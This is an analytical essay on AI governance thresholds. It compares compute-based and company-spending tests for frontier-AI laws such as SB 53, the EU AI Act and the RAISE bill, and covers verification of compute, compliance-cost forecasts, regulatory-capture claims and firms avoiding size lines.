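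**Computation used to answer questions** doesn't count toward the training total. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem on 20 percent of its attempts, and a program can check each answer. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. This takes ten times as much computation as one attempt, but the model and its training compute are the same.

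Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6 times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the compute thresholds in the EU Act, Biden's order and British policy and found that none attaches duties to the computation used to run a model. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts. That hundredfold gap is an illustration, not a measurement, and repeated attempts help most on problems whose answers are easy to check.

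Bommasani and colleagues point out that models for text, images and other kinds of data need vastly different amounts of compute. Epoch AI searched for audio, biology and game-playing models above 10^25 operations and found none. A general threshold at that level in practice applies to language models and a few video generators.

The threshold would have to rise about fivefold each year to keep pace with the largest runs. But if algorithms still improve at the rate above, it would have to fall by a factor of about 2.5 each year to keep covering the same level of ability. No single threshold can do both, so a legislature has to decide whether it mainly wants to limit the number of companies it supervises or to catch every model above a certain level of danger.

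*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could set its threshold at 10^25 operations "at 2023 efficiency", and the number of actual operations needed to reach it would fall as algorithms improved. There is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. The rate of improvement depends on which ability is measured, so developers and regulators would argue about how to calculate the adjustment instead of where to set the threshold.

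### Who counts the operations

Current laws rely on developers' own compute figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that neither the EU Act nor Biden's order set up an independent technical check on whether developers report their compute accurately and disclose all their large runs. The three state laws also leave developers to work out whether they have passed 10^26.

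Honest developers can also disagree about how much compute a training run used, because there is no industry standard for measuring it. The EU's guidelines settle many of the measurement choices, but the state laws define what to count only in broad terms.

Outsiders can do little to correct a wrong compute figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most demanding systems. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by reliability. "Confident" estimates may be off by a factor of three, "likely" ones by ten and "speculative" ones by thirty. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so it can't tell whether the model exceeds the US threshold.

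Cloud companies hold better evidence in their billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates these records as usable today, but each provider has them only for its own customers. They also don't cover developers that train in their own data centres. That leaves out Google and Meta, which own much of their computing hardware, so a regulator would have to inspect those companies' internal records instead.

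Chips could eventually count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they exist for debugging and would not be reliable evidence against a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, which means between 2032 and 2034 if work started now. Until then, a compute threshold works best with companies that have a reputation to protect and records that a court can order them to produce.

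### Keeping the threshold as a first filter, or replacing it

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these limits but argue that the alternatives are worse ways to decide which developers to look at first. Unlike a compute estimate, a capability test can't be run until the model is trained, costs a lot, and can give different results depending on who runs it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also points out that showing a model has an ability is much easier than proving it lacks one. A developer could therefore find it hard to show that a capability rule doesn't apply to it.

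The same article suggests setting the threshold below the level that causes concern, to allow for later improvements. If concern starts with models as capable as one from a 10^26 run before any further training, and further training adds the equivalent of 5 to 30 times more compute, the threshold should be between about 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. The EU's figure, which Anthropic also proposed for the United States, falls in that range. But a lower threshold also covers more harmless models, and Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly.

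In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues for replacing the 10^26 compute threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities. In Maldonado's view, the threshold never had a strong technical basis, since Biden's order adopted it when no model on the market had reached it, and it now threatens to burden harmless models while models with identical abilities fall under different rules. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write the new definition in consultation with companies and update it regularly.

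This would deal with both kinds of error, which no change to the compute figure can do. But the agency would still need a simpler test to choose which models to evaluate, and compute is the obvious candidate. Maldonado's definition would therefore work better as a second step after a compute threshold than as a replacement for one.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Frontier AI Auditing*, although they define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They concede that imperfect proxies such as compute are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They also suggest giving technically skilled regulators the power to grant exemptions quickly. That would help a mid-sized European developer more than the current right to contest the EU's presumption, which has no deadline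 for an answer.

The argument that small firms can't reach the threshold is getting weaker. Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI* that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. If rental prices fall to match, the run of 10^25 operations that now costs $12 million will cost about $5.5 million in two years, and a run of 10^26 will cost about $56 million. More start-ups and the larger university projects could then afford the smaller run. In the United States, size tests would still exempt most of them from the heavier duties. The EU's upper tier has no size test, so a start-up above the threshold would be bound unless it won a challenge or the Commission raised the threshold.

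## Whether duties should attach to the model or to the company

Under a compute threshold, a single training run determines whether a company is regulated. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would use the company's total spending instead. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on compute.

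### Why count what a company spends

They mainly argue that much of the danger comes from how a company works. A lab might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build powerful models, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its security systems. It might also own one model that is skilled at acting autonomously but has no virology expertise, and a weaker model that has a lot. Neither model is very dangerous by itself, but the two could be dangerous together. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

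Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A regulator can approve a drug once, because pills don't usually become riskier after leaving the factory. But a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

Company-wide duties also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain their models and change the software around them, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify which changes make a model new. A company could instead report at fixed intervals on any dangerous ability it has found in anything it trains, stores or uses. California requires release reports only for models that took more than 10^26 operations, even from a company in its upper tier, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 reportedly took less. Regular company-wide reports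 would include any dangerous abilities the company found in those models.

Spending is also harder to misjudge than training compute. A regulator measuring compute has to decide whether to count a run that failed and was restarted, or the operations of a model that keeps learning after release. A company's research budget includes the cost of both. Errors in measuring spending also matter less for the largest labs. Outsiders can't tell whether Claude Opus 4 is above 10^26 operations, but OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 is about 50 times the $1 billion in the sample clause, so even a large accounting error wouldn't change whether the clause covers OpenAI.

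Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a different objection, that capability triggers give a company a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since it takes on duties only if it finds one. A spending test doesn't have this problem.

### The case for keeping compute

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two staff members of the Institute for Law & AI writing in their own names, had defended compute thresholds three months earlier in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, which responded to the draft of California's expert report. They preferred, "at present", to combine compute with other tests rather than use company-level thresholds. They suggested judging a threshold by how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly a company can predict whether it applies, and how well it adapts over time.

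In their view, compute does well on the first three. Models trained with more compute still tend to perform better, even when developers also spend heavily on running them. A company can't easily fake a large difference in compute, and it usually knows which side of the threshold it is on. Compute does less well on adaptability, so they would add capability tests and have a competent agency update the definition regularly.

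Spending is weaker as a measure of risk. At the prices used so far, the run that produced DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $4 million. DeepSeek's total research budget is surely much larger, but a company could build a model of that quality while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a company-based rule may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer.

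The comparison with banks also supports this objection. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for stricter bank supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was below the new threshold, with about $209 billion, when it collapsed in March 2023. Its failure still threatened other banks, and the government protected all its depositors to stop the panic from spreading. The threshold was only part of the problem, because supervisors had also been slow to act on weaknesses they knew about.

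A spending threshold would also need updating, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to happen less often than with a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But budgets are growing quickly. A lab that spends $120 million a year will pass $1 billion in two years if it triples its budget annually, as OpenAI roughly did with its computing commitment in 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a trend in which a single large frontier training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

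A law can combine the two positions by using one test to choose companies and then regulating everything those companies do. California's law already works this way. It covers any company that does a training run above 10^26 operations, and if the company's revenue is high enough, its safety plan must also cover internal use of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such a combination a sensible intermediate step.

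A better rule would cover any company that has either trained a model above 10^26 operations or spent $1 billion in a year. That would include a big lab whose efficient models all fall below the compute threshold, a lab with no revenue, and a developer that spends less but does one very large training run. It would still miss a low-cost developer as capable as DeepSeek was in early 2025.

### How California's experts compared thresholds

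Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer, the cost of a model, the model itself or its impact. The table uses their examples. Its last two columns show when a company can know the figure and whether outsiders can check it, which are two of their criteria.

| Basis | Example for AI | Example from another field | When the figure is known | Who else can check it |
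|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | number of employees | US firms with at most 10 employees don't have to keep certain injury logs | before training | anyone with access to staff records |
| Cost | training compute | a plant needs an air-pollution permit if it could emit 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on its type | before training, as an estimate | whoever runs the data centre |
| Model | score on a test of finding software flaws | limit on lead in children's products | after training | an evaluator who can repeat the test |
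| Impact | number of commercial users | the EU's threshold of 45 million users for online platforms | after release | sometimes nobody, if the model is open-weight |

Their third criterion is how easily people can agree on a way to measure the figure. Employees are easy to count, while experts still disagree about how to test for dangerous abilities.

Their default advice is to choose the threshold that matches the law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue, and one meant to prevent misuse can rely on test results. Most of the American rules aim both to reduce catastrophic risk and to spare small companies, so they combine compute with company size.

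Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic company-level tests, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may be small by conventional measures such as headcount. That reason barely applies to a test based on AI research spending, which does not depend on headcount or unrelated business, but their example of DeepSeek does count against such a test.

A spending test does fairly well on the three criteria. A company knows its budget before it starts a run, and accountants can measure the total once the law specifies how to divide the cost of shared chips and staff. Outsiders would struggle to check a private company's spending without its cooperation, but the same is true of its training compute.

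### What compliance costs

There is little evidence for the main argument for a size test, which is that small companies can't afford to comply. No covered company appears to have published what SB 53 or the EU's upper tier has cost it, so the available numbers are forecasts, mostly for versions of rules that never took effect.

The most detailed forecast is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It estimates what the European Parliament's draft duties would cost developers of general-purpose models. It assumes that a company would hire five extra people for three months at San Francisco salaries to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 operations, and that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the work by a third. With outside evaluations, documentation and quality management added, the total is about €824,000 at 10^24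 operations, €981,000 at 10^25 and €1.4 million at 10^26.

The compliance cost therefore rises by only about 70 percent when compute rises a hundredfold, and it falls from 1.34 percent to 0.07 percent of the investment in the model. But The Future Society's investment figures include buying the chips and paying a year of wages for a staff like OpenAI's. At 10^25 operations, the investment is €234 million, while renting chips for the same run costs about $12 million. Compliance would take a much larger share of the budget of a company that rents.

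Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate the work involved (Rinehart 2025, *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign of how uncertain the cost is.

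When the US Commerce Department proposed rules for the reports required by Executive Order 14110, it estimated that up to 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups called this far too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, also repeats an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, but it came from the head of a firm that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Government estimates of paperwork can be badly wrong in either direction. Federal auditors who reviewed 200 of them in 2018 found one that was up to $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

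The table applies these forecasts to a small developer that spends $50 million a year and a large one that spends $20 billion. It values each hour at $148, a consultant's rate that Rinehart quotes, and converts euros at $1.15.

| Forecast | Highest yearly cost | Share of $50 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, reporting rule | $49,000 | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
| Rinehart's language models, RAISE bill | $416,000 | 0.8% | 0.002% |
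| Cryptocurrency executive, reporting rule | $815,500 | 1.6% | 0.004% |
| The Future Society, draft EU duties for one model at 10^25 | $1.1 million | 2.3% | 0.006% |

The forecast costs are the same for both developers, but the small developer's budget is 400 times smaller, so the costs take up a share 400 times larger. A large developer that trains several models a year would pay more than the last row shows, but still a tiny share of its budget. Even for the small developer, the highest forecast is about a tenth of what it would pay to rent chips for one run of 10^25 operations.

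The small developer would also be exempt from most of these rules. The American rules apply from 10^26 operations, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that a training run of that size costs around $100 million, which already excludes small organisations. Only the EU's upper tier, which has no size test, would bind the small developer.

Some estimates are larger. One is that the EU Act could account for up to 17 percent of an AI system's cost, which *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues. The Act had no rules for general-purpose models at that time. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's statistical office put the cost of a high-risk system at about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after. Those figures are for products such as hiring software, so they are a poor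 guide to what a model developer would pay.

None of the forecasts in the table includes the cost of delay, which could be the largest item for a small company. The Future Society assumed four months of internal evaluation for a model at 10^25 operations. If the small developer had to finish that before release and could do nothing else in the meantime, it would spend about $17 million while it waited, 15 times the compliance bill. In practice it would do much of the testing alongside other work, but the example suggests lawmakers who want to help small companies should focus more on deadlines than paperwork.

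### Whether large labs back these rules to hold back rivals

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in August 2026 that the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs.

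Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can check which rules it supported and whom those rules cover.

| Rule | What companies did | How it treats small developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed it | exempt below 10^26; light duties above it if revenue is $500 million or less |
| New York's RAISE bill of 2025 | IBM and Meta objected | exempt unless they had spent over $100 million on training |
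| Illinois's SB 315 | Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the lobbying against it | no audit if revenue is $500 million or less |
| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | Anthropic wrote it | exempt unless AI revenue passes $500 million or research spending $1 billion |
| EU Code of Practice | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed; Meta refused | full safety duties above 10^25, whatever the company's size |

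xAI took a middle course on the EU code and signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

The table doesn't support the simple version of the charge. The American rules that Anthropic backed or wrote spare small companies, and the companies that complained on behalf of small developers in New York were IBM and Meta. The EU is the exception, but Anthropic's signing of the code is weak evidence that it supports the 10^25 threshold, because the Act also applies to companies that don't sign. According to the think tank interface, the code's drafters also expected its safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time.

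A subtler version of the charge is more plausible. In its statement on SB 53, Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework reflects practices it had followed for years. A law that requires such practices costs Anthropic little, but costs large competitors more if they have been less careful. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, sees this as a reason for regulation. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he argues that a common minimum standard protects careful companies from the pressure to take shortcuts when they need profits or new investment. A company would support such a law whether it wanted to burden its rivals or make them safer, so Anthropic's motive can't be inferred from its support.

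The charge would be stronger if Anthropic's leaked draft bill turned out to drop the framework's size test, but Sacks's point about growing companies holds either way.

Kahn notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, though he accepts that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is loose, because opening a restaurant costs far less than a $125 million training run. Amodei thinks the cost of compute tends to concentrate the industry. If the forecasts above are roughly right, that cost protects the leading labs from competition far more than reporting rules do, though a licence with a long queue could protect them more than reporting rules would.

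### Staying just below a size line

Any size test gives a company near the threshold a reason to stay under it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many firms there had just under 50 employees and far fewer had just over.

There is no comparable evidence for AI. California's size test has applied only since January 2026, and so few companies are near $500 million in revenue that a cluster just below the threshold would be hard to detect. At the compliance costs forecast so far, few would turn away customers to avoid the duties. A lab with $495 million in revenue that sold another $20 million of services at a 50% profit margin would gain $10 million and take on perhaps $1 million in compliance costs. If the higher tier also meant waiting months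 for a licence before each release, the lab might refuse the sale.

Moving revenue on paper is much easier. Because California's test uses revenue from one calendar year, a lab could sign a large contract in January instead of December and stay in the lower tier for another year. The FRONTIER Act's three-year totals, recalculated every month, make this harder. A lab could avoid a spending test in similar ways, such as by postponing an order for chips. The words "plans to spend" in Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would cover some of these cases, but only if the regulator can see the company's budget.

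*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes the same incentive under the EU Act. Because compliance is expensive and fines are heavy, companies have reason to escape as many duties as they can without breaking the letter of the law. Careful lawyers will therefore look for weak definitions before anyone considers breaking the rules openly.

### Affiliates and acquisitions

A company could also split its research among subsidiaries to keep each under the threshold. California prevents this by counting affiliates' revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that American law has other remedies. Courts can ignore the legal separation between companies when owners abuse it, labour law can treat closely connected firms as one employer, and bank regulators look for common control. They also expect such evasion to be obvious, because so few companies work at the frontier. They are probably right, but a lawsuit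 over a sham subsidiary could outlast the development of several models, so a clear rule on affiliates is safer.

A rule that combines affiliates' spending can still miss partnerships. Suppose a cloud company lets a lab use $800 million worth of chips in return for a minority stake, and the lab spends another $300 million in cash. The cloud company doesn't control the lab, so it isn't an affiliate. The lab exceeds a $1 billion threshold only if the chips count as spending. A spending test should therefore count computing at its market price, whoever pays for it.

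Counting affiliates' revenue also gives large AI developers a slight advantage in buying small labs. If a manufacturer with $2 billion in sales buys a lab that has $30 million in revenue and has trained a model above 10^26 operations, California's upper-tier duties apply, and the manufacturer has to set up a compliance programme from nothing. Google or OpenAI already has one, so the lab is worth slightly more to them. The programme costs about $1 million a year, which is trivial compared with the price of such a lab. The advantage could be larger under a rule that requires a permanent outside evaluator or a licence.

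Expensive duties could also persuade a small lab to sell itself before it reaches the threshold. Brundage and colleagues warn that start-ups unable to go through even a basic audit might decide not to launch a product. Selling to a company that already has auditors would be an obvious alternative. This is a prediction, since no AI law has yet required such an audit.

Lawmakers can weaken all these incentives by adding fewer duties at each threshold. Arnold and Bernardo recommend tiers, with lighter duties for smaller companies, and a way to exempt a developer whose model has shown little risk after months of use. California has two tiers, but a frontier developer has no duty to write a safety plan until its revenue passes $500 million, when it takes on nearly all the law's duties at once. The state could instead require a short plan at $100 million, the full plan at $500 million, and reports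 on internal use once a company spends heavily on research, whatever its revenue.
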